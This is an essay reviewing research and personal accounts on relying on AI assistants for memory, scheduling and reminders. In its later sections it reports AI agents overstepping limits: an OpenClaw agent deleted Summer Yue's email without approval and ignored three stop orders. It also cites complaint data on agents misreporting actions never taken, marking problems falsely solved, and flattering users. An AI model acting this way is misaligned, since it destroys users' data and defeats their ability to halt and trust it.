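In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before about which tasks they would delegate to it. The survey ran between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote descriptions of 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each respondent rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

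Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). The other areas fell between 1.93 and 2.26, close to "a moderate amount". People disagreed more than these averages suggest. For personal finance, 17% of answers were for handing over everything and 19% were for handing over nothing. Across all areas, people chose complete automation 15% of the time.

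Trust had by far the strongest association with these preferences. In Wheeler and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Someone who trusted the agent completely would want about 1.9 points more than someone who didn't trust it at all, other things being equal. People wanted less automation if they worried that it would make life less exciting or fulfilling, a concern that corresponds to Danaher's intrinsic value. But the difference between the least and most worried was only about 0.3 points. Privacy concerns had no association with these preferences once the model accounted for the other factors.

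The respondents were also willing to pay a little for this help. Their median offer to have a single task automated was $5 a month, and 30.5% of the offers were zero.

#### Who has the last word

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person controls the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted an agent to work autonomously as long as they could review major changes.

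Their own count supports this less firmly than the quotations do. Respondents who wanted at least a little automation could describe how the AI should do the task, and they gave 2,156 usable answers. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of these, asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0%, and asked for both in 25.6%. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned keeping the right to review, choose, approve or overrule. For appointment scheduling, respondents asked the AI to do the job itself in 76.8% of answers, but that figure is rough because each task had fewer than 60 ratings on average.

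The 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want the last word. Nobody asked them directly, and many may have assumed that an agent would check with them before doing anything important. People who wanted no AI at all never saw the question. Respondents also trusted a human and an AI working together (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI agent alone (3.02), and about as much as a human worker alone (3.41). This is some indirect evidence that many people want a human involved, but it is less clear how many would insist on approving each action.

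There are good reasons to insist on approval in a case like Anna's. An agent can find every free slot at the dentist's, but it may have no record of her promise to collect a friend from the station that afternoon. Approving the booking takes her a few seconds and lets her use what only she knows. But it only helps if she thinks about the request, and a person who gets 20 a day may stop doing so.

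Approving an AI's suggestions may not feel much like control either. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (August 2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. People tended to disown work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". People kept a sense of ownership when they had led the process, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten the result.

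The survey was small, with 64 usable responses, mostly from heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks and universities. But it suggests that the loss of ownership is harmless for some tasks. The tasks that didn't feel like people's own were often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they could have done but would rather not have had to do. In 63% of these cases, people said they could definitely have managed without AI, compared with 42% for tasks that felt like their own. Few people need to feel that they wrote a message to the dentist themselves, but it would matter more if Anna stopped feeling that how she spends her weekends was her own choice.

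Neither survey observed people using an agent over time, which is an important limit. Wheeler and colleagues asked about hypothetical tasks, and a person who is happy to let an agent book flights may change her mind after it books the wrong one. Or she may start with strict approval rules and drop them after a month without mistakes. It would be useful to know which is more common.

### What people actually ask ChatGPT

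Usage records don't depend on answers to hypothetical questions. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a September 2025 study of conversations on consumer accounts. Three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Practical guidance, which includes personalised advice such as a workout plan or ideas for a hobby, made up about 29%, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the United Nations University's summary of the same study.

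OpenAI also divided messages by what the user was trying to do. In 49% of them, people were asking for information or advice. Another 40% were requests to produce something. That category combines planning with drafting text and programming, so it doesn't show what share of messages involved planning.

Personal use has been growing relative to work use. UNU puts non-work messages at over 70% in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported on later OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations, in which the work share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reported that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in 2026, although messages involving images and other media had grown to 7.8%.

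Most of this is advice, which people read and then act on or ignore. That is quite different from relying on a second brain to keep track of their commitments. Counting messages also understates how much people use assistants for organisation. If Anna asks once for a briefing every morning, she may get 365 briefings a year from a single message, while someone who asks for a recipe every evening sends 365 messages. An agent that sorts email in the background may not need any messages.

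### Does heavy use go with weaker thinking?

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) appears to measure the harm that the Claude users feared. Gerlich recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom, mainly through social media advertising, and gave them a 23-item questionnaire. Those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking and higher on cognitive offloading. From this he concludes that offloading partly explains why AI use reduces critical thinking.

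All eight critical-thinking items in Gerlich's published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, for instance on how often they compare several sources or how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. The scores therefore reflect how people see their own critical thinking, not how good it is. Gerlich says that the questionnaire draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but that test has people evaluate arguments and reason about realistic situations. Someone who overrates her own judgement would score higher on Gerlich's items than someone who frankly admits to trusting her assistant.

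The offloading items are a problem for anyone interested in personal organisation. In one, respondents report how often they use a phone or other device to remember tasks or information. A careful person who puts every appointment in her calendar therefore gets a high offloading score, though using a calendar doesn't imply that she reasons badly. In another, respondents say whether technology has made finding information faster, which is more about the technology than the person.

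Gerlich's results are also inconsistent. He gives two different correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 and −0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring them gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which would be either 24% or 46%. In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another one, and he stated that his conclusions were unaffected. Even the corrected paper gives the same figures for the effect of education on critical thinking as for its effect on "deep thinking activities", such as reading or solving puzzles, though two different outcomes should not produce the same figures.

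Even without these problems, the survey couldn't show whether heavy AI use or weak checking habits came first, because it measured everything at one time. People who dislike checking sources may be drawn to AI because it spares them the trouble. Age could also contribute, since the youngest participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower. And 48.5% of the sample held doctorates, so the results may not apply to the general population. At most, the survey is evidence that people who report using AI a lot also tend to report fewer checking habits. This matters because users with few such habits are less likely to catch an assistant's mistakes, whatever the cause.

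Zeineb Farhat's *When AI Thinks for Us* (2026) uses long interviews rather than scores. Farhat spoke for 45 to 60 minutes with each of 45 people in France aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT every day. Many described weaker memory, shorter attention and less trust in their own judgement, as Petrova reports in *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation* (2026). Some had started asking ChatGPT to confirm simple choices, such as the wording of a basic email.

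One student said they used to take notes and review them, but now ask ChatGPT whenever a question comes up and remember less as a result. This suggests a mechanism that a survey could easily miss. The notes stored the material and also made the student go over it again. Once ChatGPT could answer the questions, the student no longer had a reason to review. A second brain in the form of a wiki written by a model could have the same effect on an owner who never reads it.

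Another participant recalled an actual outage during a work project and said, "I felt completely paralyzed without it". This is better evidence of dependence than a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the participant had lost an ability or merely hadn't planned for the work to take longer. Other interviewees gave ChatGPT the tedious parts of a task, used its output as a starting point and felt more confident about difficult work.

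Farhat's interviews can show that such experiences occur and what people make of them, but not how common the experiences are, because 45 daily users in one age group aren't representative of users in general. Farhat also didn't test anyone's memory or compare the interviewees with people who don't use ChatGPT. A student whose memory feels worse may be right, but the feeling could also come from taking harder courses or from having read that ChatGPT is bad for memory.

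### A journalist's wiki

Personal accounts may not be representative, but they can describe one arrangement in enough detail to show how the work is divided between the person and the AI. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes just over a month of using a wiki built on Karpathy's idea. He had Claude go through the whole archive of his newsletter, Platformer, and write pages on the people, companies and concepts he had covered since 2020. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script works out where they belong. The wiki now has more than 1,440 pages.

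Newton had tried to solve this problem before. He used to keep pages on long-running stories, such as the idea that AI could cause massive job losses, and add links to them by hand. As the pages multiplied, he fell behind and then became reluctant to start new ones. He also tried an AI agent that searched his saved links in Notion. It worked well enough, but it took effort and often left out its sources, so he never made a habit of it.

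The wiki has helped him most with complicated stories that change every few days, such as a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before writing or going on a podcast, he would open the wiki's page on the breach to refresh his memory, then check the original articles in case the model had invented anything. He says this saved him "tons of time" even with the checking. The wiki also gives him ideas. When he noticed a page on AI and Congress, he read the recent stories collected there and later pitched the subject as a podcast segment.

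In return, Newton has to maintain the system almost constantly. Pages grow too long and need condensing, and an error in the code can stop one of the processes until he fixes it. He found Claude's compressed prose so hard to read that he had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite much of the system. Karpathy's description of the effort as "near zero" is therefore only half right in Newton's case. The model does the filing he had failed to keep up with before, but he now has to look after the software. That may suit people who enjoy such work, as he plainly does, but not those who just want to find their notes.

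Newton is careful about recommending the wiki, which he calls too clunky and too specific to him. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, whose model built it. He says the best test of whether an app makes him more productive is whether he keeps using it, and three apps from earlier years have passed that test. The wiki is only a month old, too new to have passed.

His use of the wiki is a good example of reliance without over-reliance. He uses it to recall what happened, then checks the originals before he says anything in public. This works because his sources are published articles that he can reopen. Much of what goes into a personal second brain has no such original. If Anna mentions to her assistant that she has promised to call her aunt on Sunday, and it records Saturday, she can check the entry only against her own memory.

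### People with ADHD and other planning difficulties

Many people in Anthropic's interviews who had difficulties with executive function described AI as especially helpful. They used it to help with planning, memory and follow-through. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a common cause of such difficulties.

We might expect larger benefits for this group because they have more room to improve. In the earlier example, the assistant raised Anna from 85% to 97% of her small commitments, a gain of 24 points a week. Someone who has always kept only 60% would gain 74 points a week if the assistant brought them to 97% too. All of that gain would be real, because this person never had a higher rate to lose. But it is far from certain that they would reach 97%, because a reminder only helps if the person stops what they are doing and acts on it, which may be what they find difficult.

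In *I Have ADHD. My AI Agent Is the Best and Worst Thing*, Pawel Jozefiak (2026) gives an unusually balanced account of living with an agent he calls Wiz. When he has an idea, he dictates it at once, often in a long voice note. Wiz files the note and, if it has enough detail, builds a first version overnight. Jozefiak then gets a message with something to look at and needs about a minute to decide whether to continue.

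He thinks the main benefit is that the agent takes over the operational work around an idea, such as setting up folders and getting a program to run. That work used to take so much effort that many of his ideas went no further. Now he can choose between working prototypes, and according to Wiz he drops more than half of them without regret.

The harm comes from the same ease. Before he had an agent, starting something took effort. He either left an idea in a list he never read again or dropped everything to work on it at once. He came to think this friction had been "protecting me from myself". With Wiz he can start a project in one sentence, so he switches between projects even more than before. He says the agent can keep eight threads open while his brain can hold one.

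His remedy is to limit his current list to three things. He also built a feature that nudges him when the number rises or it gets late. The assistant itself imposed no limit, since an agent will accept a ninth project as readily as the first. A paper to-do list, by contrast, becomes unpleasant as it grows, and its owner eventually stops adding to it. A person who struggles to choose between projects may therefore need a tool that sometimes makes starting harder.

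Jozefiak also advises people with ADHD not to supervise the agent while it works, because watching it uses up the attention they are trying to save. He suggests giving it a job, doing something else and judging the result later. This is sensible for prototypes, because he can throw a bad one away and lose only a minute. It would be poor advice for an agent that answers his email, because a mistake would already have reached someone else by the time he checked.

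Some parts of the account deserve less weight than others. Jozefiak writes a newsletter about working with agents and built this one himself, so he is more skilled and more enthusiastic than most users. Wiz wrote one passage, at his request, about their collaboration. The passage praises his habits, but a language model's favourable description of its owner isn't independent evidence that the arrangement works. Jozefiak also predicts that agents will make people with ADHD "obviously valuable" employees, which is a lot to conclude from one person's experience. His description of the extra switching is more persuasive, partly because he reports this drawback despite his enthusiasm.

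Neither he nor Anthropic compared an AI assistant with a simpler aid, such as a phone alarm or a friend who calls to check on progress. A useful trial would give people with ADHD one or the other for several months and count the appointments they kept and the projects they started and finished. If it counted only the projects they started, an assistant could look successful even if it led people to finish fewer.

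People with a memory impairment would need a separate trial. They could gain even more than people with ADHD, but they are less able to catch a wrong entry. If Anna's assistant wrongly moves her dentist appointment from Thursday to Wednesday, she may remember that she chose Thursday, whereas Otto would go on Wednesday.

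## How reliable the assistant's memory is: tests and reported failures

Whether Anna relies on her assistant too much depends on how often it is wrong and how often she would find out. The earlier calculations used assumed error rates of one wrong appointment in 200, or one in 1,000. Researchers have only recently started to measure how well assistants remember over long periods of use. They have found memory ranging from nearly perfect to nearly useless, depending mostly on how the assistant stores what users tell it.

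### A notebook over fifty conversations

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant's memory gets worse as its history grows. They generated histories of 50 conversations between a user and an assistant, and planted facts about the user, such as a library membership number, in the first eight. Later conversations brought in similar facts about other people, such as an uncle's and a cousin's membership numbers. Some details also changed, such as where the user went to work. At ten points in the history, the researchers asked the assistant for these facts and compared its replies with an answer key.

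Researchers compared ten memory systems, one of which resembles the memory files of a personal agent. After each conversation, the model receives its current notebook and the text of the conversation, and can add, rewrite or delete notes. It never sees the conversation again, so it has to answer later questions from the notebook alone.

The table shows the percentage of early facts that three small models got right after the 50th conversation, with the notebook and three alternatives.

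| How the assistant remembers | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the whole history | 8 | 94 | 97 |
| Keeps a notebook | 19 | 87 | 92 |
| Searches the raw conversations | 58 | 62 | 69 |
| Keeps a rolling summary | 7 | 2 | 8 |

Newer models are far better than older ones at keeping a notebook, but they improve much less when they rely on search, because a model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return. The rolling summary fails with every model. The researchers limited it to about 2% of the length of the conversations it replaced, and a higher limit might have preserved more information.

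Even the best notebook failed on about one fact in 12. If Anna's assistant got her appointments wrong that often, and a dental cleaning is worth an hour of her time, she would lose almost five minutes on average by skipping a ten-second check. The real error rate for her is probably lower, because the researchers tested each fact alongside 12 competing ones, and most people don't tell an assistant about 12 relatives' dentists. With Claude Haiku 5.5, only 1% of the facts had disappeared from the notebook, so in most failures the notebook still held the right answer and the model didn't use it.

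#### How a fact disappears

Zhu and colleagues followed one fact through two of the systems. In the fourth conversation, a user mentioned being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence and never brought it up again.

GPT-6 Luna kept a summary that it rewrote after every conversation. The line about the brand stayed in the summary for 30 conversations but moved towards the end as the summary grew. The summary then began to exceed its word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end. By the 35th conversation, the brand was no longer in the summary.

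GPT-4o mini kept a notebook, in which it recorded VelvetEssence, slightly wrongly, as a preferred store. After the user mentioned a neighbour's favourite cosmetics, the model gave the neighbour's brand as the user's own, although the original note was still there. After the 24th conversation, it deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five, and later named a brand that the user's old roommate liked. With the notebook, the model mostly gave confident wrong answers to the later questions, whereas with the summary it at least admitted that the answer was missing for most of them.

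Changing the model can also damage a memory store. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 after 30 conversations, the share of early facts preserved in the rolling summary ended up 64 percentage points lower than if they had kept Haiku 4.5. Stores that kept the original text hardly changed. A user might therefore lose old notes because of an upgrade that improves the assistant in other ways.

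#### Outdated entries

Systems that search old conversations keep every version of a fact, so the search may bring up the wrong one. For details that had changed, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an outdated version 56% of the time when it searched the raw conversations and 4% of the time when it kept a notebook.

The test exaggerates this problem for most personal facts, because each detail had 24 versions. An address rarely changes that often, though the time of a weekly meeting might. In a longer test with only six versions, GPT-6 Luna found the current one 97% of the time by searching.

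### From answering questions to doing things

Some older tests of assistants' memory now look solved. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about facts that have changed and some that the history can't answer. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports a score of 95.6% for its developers' own system, and at least 92.2% with each of eight models.

But *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that such tests judge an assistant's answers, not whether it acts on the latest information. Users are more likely to ask an agent to email their dentist than to quiz it on the dentist's name. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of request. For example, they paired the question "Who is my current nutritionist?" with the task of drafting an email to the nutritionist about a meal plan. Accuracy was lower when the assistant needed the fact for a task than when it was asked for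 the fact directly. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and only a minority included a request for the missing detail.

*P-ContextBench* (2026) found a similar drop across five kinds of task, from recalling personal facts to acting on them. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89% on the first kind and 55% on the last. The share of tasks it got right three times in a row fell from 73% to 3%. The second measure matters more for a daily briefing, which has to work every morning. Adding misleading material made almost no difference, which suggests the models mainly had trouble updating and applying what they found.

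Assistants also should not always use the personal information they have stored. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that scored 67.7% on PersonaMem-v2, a test of how assistants apply what they have learned about a user, 13.9 points ahead of its strongest competitor. When the user had asked the assistant to forget something, Reglos responded correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for Mem0, a competing system. All the systems did badly when a preference belonged to someone other than the user, with Reglos getting 35.4% of these cases right.

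The developers of Reglos traced its errors to their causes. In 16% of them, the system had never stored a fact that the user had stated. In 4%, it had stored the fact but didn't find it. In 31%, the model received the right evidence but still gave a different answer. Inspecting the notes would therefore reveal only some of the mistakes.

Most of these results come from small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. When Zhu and colleagues gave the larger GPT-6 Sol the complete history, it answered 99% of their questions. This is not possible when the history is too long for a model to read at once, as years of email would be.

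### How one wrong date spreads

Suppose Anna's assistant makes a single mistake when it reads an email from her dentist:

1. In March, the dentist confirms Thursday, June 11 at 3 p.m. and adds that the next opening would be June 18.
2. The assistant summarises the email as "Dentist, Thursday, June 18, 3 p.m."
3. It uses the summary to create a calendar entry, update its page on Anna's health and schedule a reminder for June 17.
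4. In June, a colleague proposes a budget meeting on the afternoon of the 11th. The calendar shows that Anna is free, so the assistant accepts.
5. Anna goes to the meeting and misses her appointment. She finds out a week later, when she arrives at the dentist's and nobody is expecting her.

An automatic check for contradictions would miss the error, because the calendar, the health page and the reminder all agree. All three are copies of one summary, so if that summary is wrong one time in 200, all three are wrong one time in 200. Three independent records with the same error rate would all be wrong only once in 8 million cases. Anna may not notice the error either, since people in experiments have often missed changes to lists stored outside their own memory.

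Reopening the email before June 11 would have revealed the mistake. So would a text reminder from the dentist, because it doesn't depend on the summary. The assistant could make such checks easier by linking each date to the original message, and it could reread that message before accepting a meeting.

Mistakes also accumulate when an agent carries out a long series of steps. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) quotes the former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes all 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

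### What goes wrong when people delegate

Benchmarks cover only the failures that their designers thought of. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues started from users' complaints instead. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories within seven groups.

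| Group | Share of cases (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0 | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8 | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3 | Reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7 | Takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8 | Gives in to the user against the evidence |
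| Exposure of information | 2.5 | Reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9 | Marks a customer's problem as solved when it isn't |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Most of the communities were about programming or building AI systems, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. Misrepresentation is especially troublesome for a second brain. If an agent reports that it has moved Anna's appointment when it hasn't, and saves that report in its notes, it may treat the change as real in later sessions.

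To learn how common the failures were, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. About half of them used agents for planning and organisation. The survey first asked for an example from memory, and only 36 people described a specific failure. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced anything similar. They said they had in 187 of 365 cases. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Interviews that rely on recall may therefore miss many failures.

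The respondents also tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. People thought they might miss serious failures such as an assistant acting without permission or reporting actions that never happened. Respondents were judging written scenarios, and the survey didn't test whether anyone caught a failure. They also couldn't report failures they had never noticed. But if the pattern holds, a user who has seen only minor mistakes has little reason to conclude that there are no major ones.

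Respondents' most common suggestion for preventing a repeat was to change the agent's instructions, which accounted for 36% of suggestions. One well-known incident shows why that may not be enough.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages without her approval.

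The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his weblog a screenshot that shows Yue trying to stop the agent from her phone. She sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the agent kept issuing commands. One of those commands was meant to trash everything older than February 15 except messages on a list to keep. Yue ran to the computer the agent was running on and shut the agent down.

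Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the smaller figure fits the date limit in the screenshot better. The loss may not have been permanent, because users can restore deleted Gmail messages from the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

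Yue blamed compaction, OpenClaw's summarising of long conversations. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Zhu and colleagues' tests showed the same kind of loss, but here the missing detail was a rule about what the agent was allowed to do. Her explanation is plausible for why the deletion started, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders.

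The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue said this had made her overconfident. The test inbox was too small to trigger the process that failed, so those weeks were poor evidence of how the workflow would perform on the real inbox.

Afterwards, the agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. This is a weak remedy because nothing forces the agent to follow a saved rule. A proper approval step would use software outside the model to block every deletion until the user confirms it, though approving many deletions separately takes effort. Yue could also have given the agent read-only access to her email, which was all it needed to make suggestions. Either measure would have protected her inbox even after the agent lost her instruction. A separate copy of her email would have let her restore everything after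 the deletions.

### Marcel Bucher's chats

Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, lost two years of work in ChatGPT without any error by the model. He described the loss in a January 2026 column for *Nature*, which Gizmodo quotes in *Professor Reports That OpenAI Deleted His Work, World Laughs in His Face*. In August 2025, Bucher switched off the "data consent" option to see whether he could still use all of ChatGPT's functions without sharing his data with OpenAI. His chats disappeared and his project folders were empty. He had saved partial copies of some material but lost much of his work on grant applications, publications, lectures and exams. OpenAI's support staff couldn't recover it.

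Bucher wrote that he saw no warning. Tangermann reports in *Scientist Horrified as ChatGPT Deletes All His Research* that OpenAI told *Nature* that deleted chats can't be recovered and that users see a confirmation prompt before permanently deleting one. This doesn't quite settle the disagreement, because Bucher described changing a privacy setting, and a prompt for deleting a chat may not have made the consequences of that change clear.

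The professor knew that ChatGPT could be wrong. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *A professor lost two years of 'carefully structured academic work' in ChatGPT*, he says he relied on "the continuity and apparent stability of the workspace", not on the accuracy of its answers. That distinction is sound, but he had no more reason to trust the storage than the answers. Users can rely too much on a company to store their work even if they check every answer its assistant gives.

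Krammer argues in *When the Bot Ate Your Homework* that the mistake was Bucher's, because he should never have used a chatbot as his main archive, and that OpenAI respected his privacy by deleting his data when he asked. Krammer concedes that the design has a gap and that clearer warnings would have helped. The criticisms of Bucher and of OpenAI both seem right. Bucher could have made regular copies, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* notes that the service has a backup function, which he apparently didn't use. OpenAI could have stated plainly that the change would erase everything, or kept the chats recoverable for a month, as Google does with email.

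A recent copy stored elsewhere would have saved nearly all of Bucher's work, whoever was to blame. Because he chose to change the setting himself, a confirmation step would have helped only if it had told him what he would lose.

### When the assistant is unavailable

Even a short interruption can cause a missed appointment, especially if the user doesn't know about it. The scheduled tasks that Anthropic added to its agent Claude Cowork in February 2026 ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open. Willison (2026) noted that Cowork skipped any task that came due at another time, then ran it once the computer woke up or the user opened the app. That delay is fine for a weekly news summary, but if Anna's laptop is asleep at 2 p.m., a reminder about her 3 p.m. appointment may not reach her until that evening.

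Agents that run in the cloud, such as OpenAI's dots, depend on the company's servers and her account rather than on her laptop. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that he "felt withdrawal" when the computer running his agent went offline for six hours, as Goldman reports. His reaction suggests attachment, but it doesn't show that he missed anything important or couldn't have managed without the agent.

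An ordinary phone calendar is an easy backup for important appointments, because it can remind Anna when the agent is down. It will also protect her if the assistant gets a date wrong, provided she copies the date and time from the dentist's email herself.

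## Studies of older aids: reminders, notes, search and navigation

Psychologists have tested phone reminders, saved files, search engines and satellite navigation for years. An AI second brain does much of what these aids do, so the results apply fairly well to storing, retrieving and reminding, but less well to ranking and deciding, which users of the older aids did themselves.

### Do people set too many reminders?

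Sam Gilbert, who co-wrote the 2016 review of cognitive offloading, designed a computer task to find out. In the version used in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020), the participant sees six numbered yellow circles in a box and drags them out through the bottom in numerical order. A new circle replaces each one until 25 have gone. Ten of the circles first appear in blue, orange or pink, which means the participant should drag them to the side of the box with that colour when their turn comes. The colour fades to yellow after two seconds, so the participant has to remember it.

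The participant can easily get round this by moving a coloured circle next to the correct side as soon as it appears and leaving it there, much as people leave a parcel by the front door so they don't forget it. People in the experiment got about 96% of the coloured circles right with these reminders, and a little over half from memory.

To measure whether people use reminders too much, the researchers put a price on them. A correct circle earns 10 points from memory but only 1 to 9 points with reminders, and the lower figure changes from round to round. A person who wants the most points should switch to reminders when the offer rises above

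break-even offer = 10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

Someone who remembers 55% of the circles and gets all of them right with reminders has a break-even offer of 5.5 points. She scores more by relying on memory when reminders earn 5 points, and more by using reminders when they earn 6. The researchers calculate the break-even offer for each person separately, so someone with a poor memory can use a lot of reminders without overusing them. They then work out the offer at which each person actually starts using reminders. A person who starts below their break-even offer uses too many.

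Most people overuse reminders. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) introduced this measure in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, and Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025) repeated the result with 600 people in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*. Their participants got 59.2% right from memory and 96.1% with reminders. On average, they underestimated their own memory by 3.6 percentage points and switched to reminders about half a point too early. People who were less confident relative to their actual performance overused reminders more, although the correlation was weak (−0.2).

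The overuse lost them very few points. Someone with exactly these average results would break even at an offer of about 6.2 points but switch to reminders at about 5.6. The only whole-number offer in between is 6, and accepting it earns 5.77 points per circle instead of 5.92, a loss of under 3% in one round out of eight. Some people did much worse, but the typical loss is small compared with the loss from having no reminders at all. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of this research by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), puts the forgetting rate in the 2020 experiments at about 45% when people relied on memory and 5% when they used reminders.

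Under-confidence explains only part of the overuse. Engeler and Gilbert trained half of their 116 participants by having them predict their score before each practice round and then showing them how close they had come. The untrained group underestimated their memory by almost 15 percentage points, and the trained group by less than one. But the trained group still switched to reminders 1.6 points too early, compared with 1.2 points for the untrained group. People also seem to use reminders because remembering is tiring. According to Gilbert and colleagues' review, the bias towards reminders shrank but didn't disappear when experimenters paid people for their points. Habit plays a part too, since people who had to use reminders in the first half of an experiment tended to keep using them when they had a choice.

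*Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* (Chiu and Gilbert, 2023) found that people set fewer reminders when setting them took more physical effort. An AI assistant removes most of that effort. Anna can mention an errand in passing, and an agent may create the reminder without her asking, so she will probably have more reminders than she needs. The extra reminders could matter because a phone alert interrupts whatever she is doing, an effect the circle task leaves out.

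The task also requires people to remember for only a few seconds, while Anna's appointment is three months away. In *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, Gilbert offered participants small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. People who had done well with the circles were more likely to remember, but the relationship was weak. Fellers, Miyatsu and Storm (2021) provide some direct evidence on reminders over longer periods in *Remembering What to Do When the Time Comes*. They asked 128 people to contact the experimenter after two days, and those who set reminders were more likely to do it.

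### When the reminders stop

Reminders may deprive people of practice at remembering. Fellers (2024) examined this in a dissertation, *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks*. Participants sorted words into categories while watching for two kinds of cue that called for a different response. Some had to remember both cues, while others got a reminder for one. Later, everyone did the task without reminders. People who had been reminded of a cue missed it more often than people who had been remembering it all along.

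Fellers and his supervisor, Benjamin Storm, have since published two online experiments with the same result. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes both. The first used data from 108 students and the second had 280 participants. The people who had relied on reminders did worse afterwards than the others had done at the start. This looks more like a failure to learn than the loss of a skill they once had. This matters for Anna, because someone who has kept appointments unaided for 20 years has already had the practice.

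Scarampi and Gilbert found no such after-effect in the circle task. One possible reason is that every round of that task brings new colours to remember, so practice on one round doesn't help much with the next, whereas Fellers's experiments repeated the same cue. If this explanation is right, reminders reduce learning more for a daily tablet at breakfast than for a one-off dentist's appointment. All of these experiments were short, and nobody has yet followed people through years of using reminders.

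### Older people and people with memory impairments

Reminders don't always help older adults more than younger ones, even though older adults generally do worse in laboratory tests of prospective memory. Scarampi and Gilbert gave the circle task to people aged 18 to 30 and 65 to 84. The older group did worse both from memory and when they could set reminders. They also overestimated their memory, while the younger group judged theirs accurately. Advice to rely less on aids would be wrong for such people, because they already use them too little.

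Ball, Peper and Robison (2024) had more encouraging results in *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory*. Their participants counted syllables in words and had to press a key whenever a target appeared. When the targets were specific words, older and younger adults did equally well. When the targets were any words from four categories, such as fruit, the older group missed more of them, but the gap closed when the category names stayed at the top of the screen. The researchers tracked eye movements and think the older adults caught up because they looked at the reminders more often.

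Automatic reminders, which an AI assistant could set, may help older people without closing the gap with younger people. In a 2012 experiment by Julie Henry and colleagues, which simulated errands on a board game, a to-do list that appeared automatically helped older and younger adults by the same amount, so the older adults remained behind.

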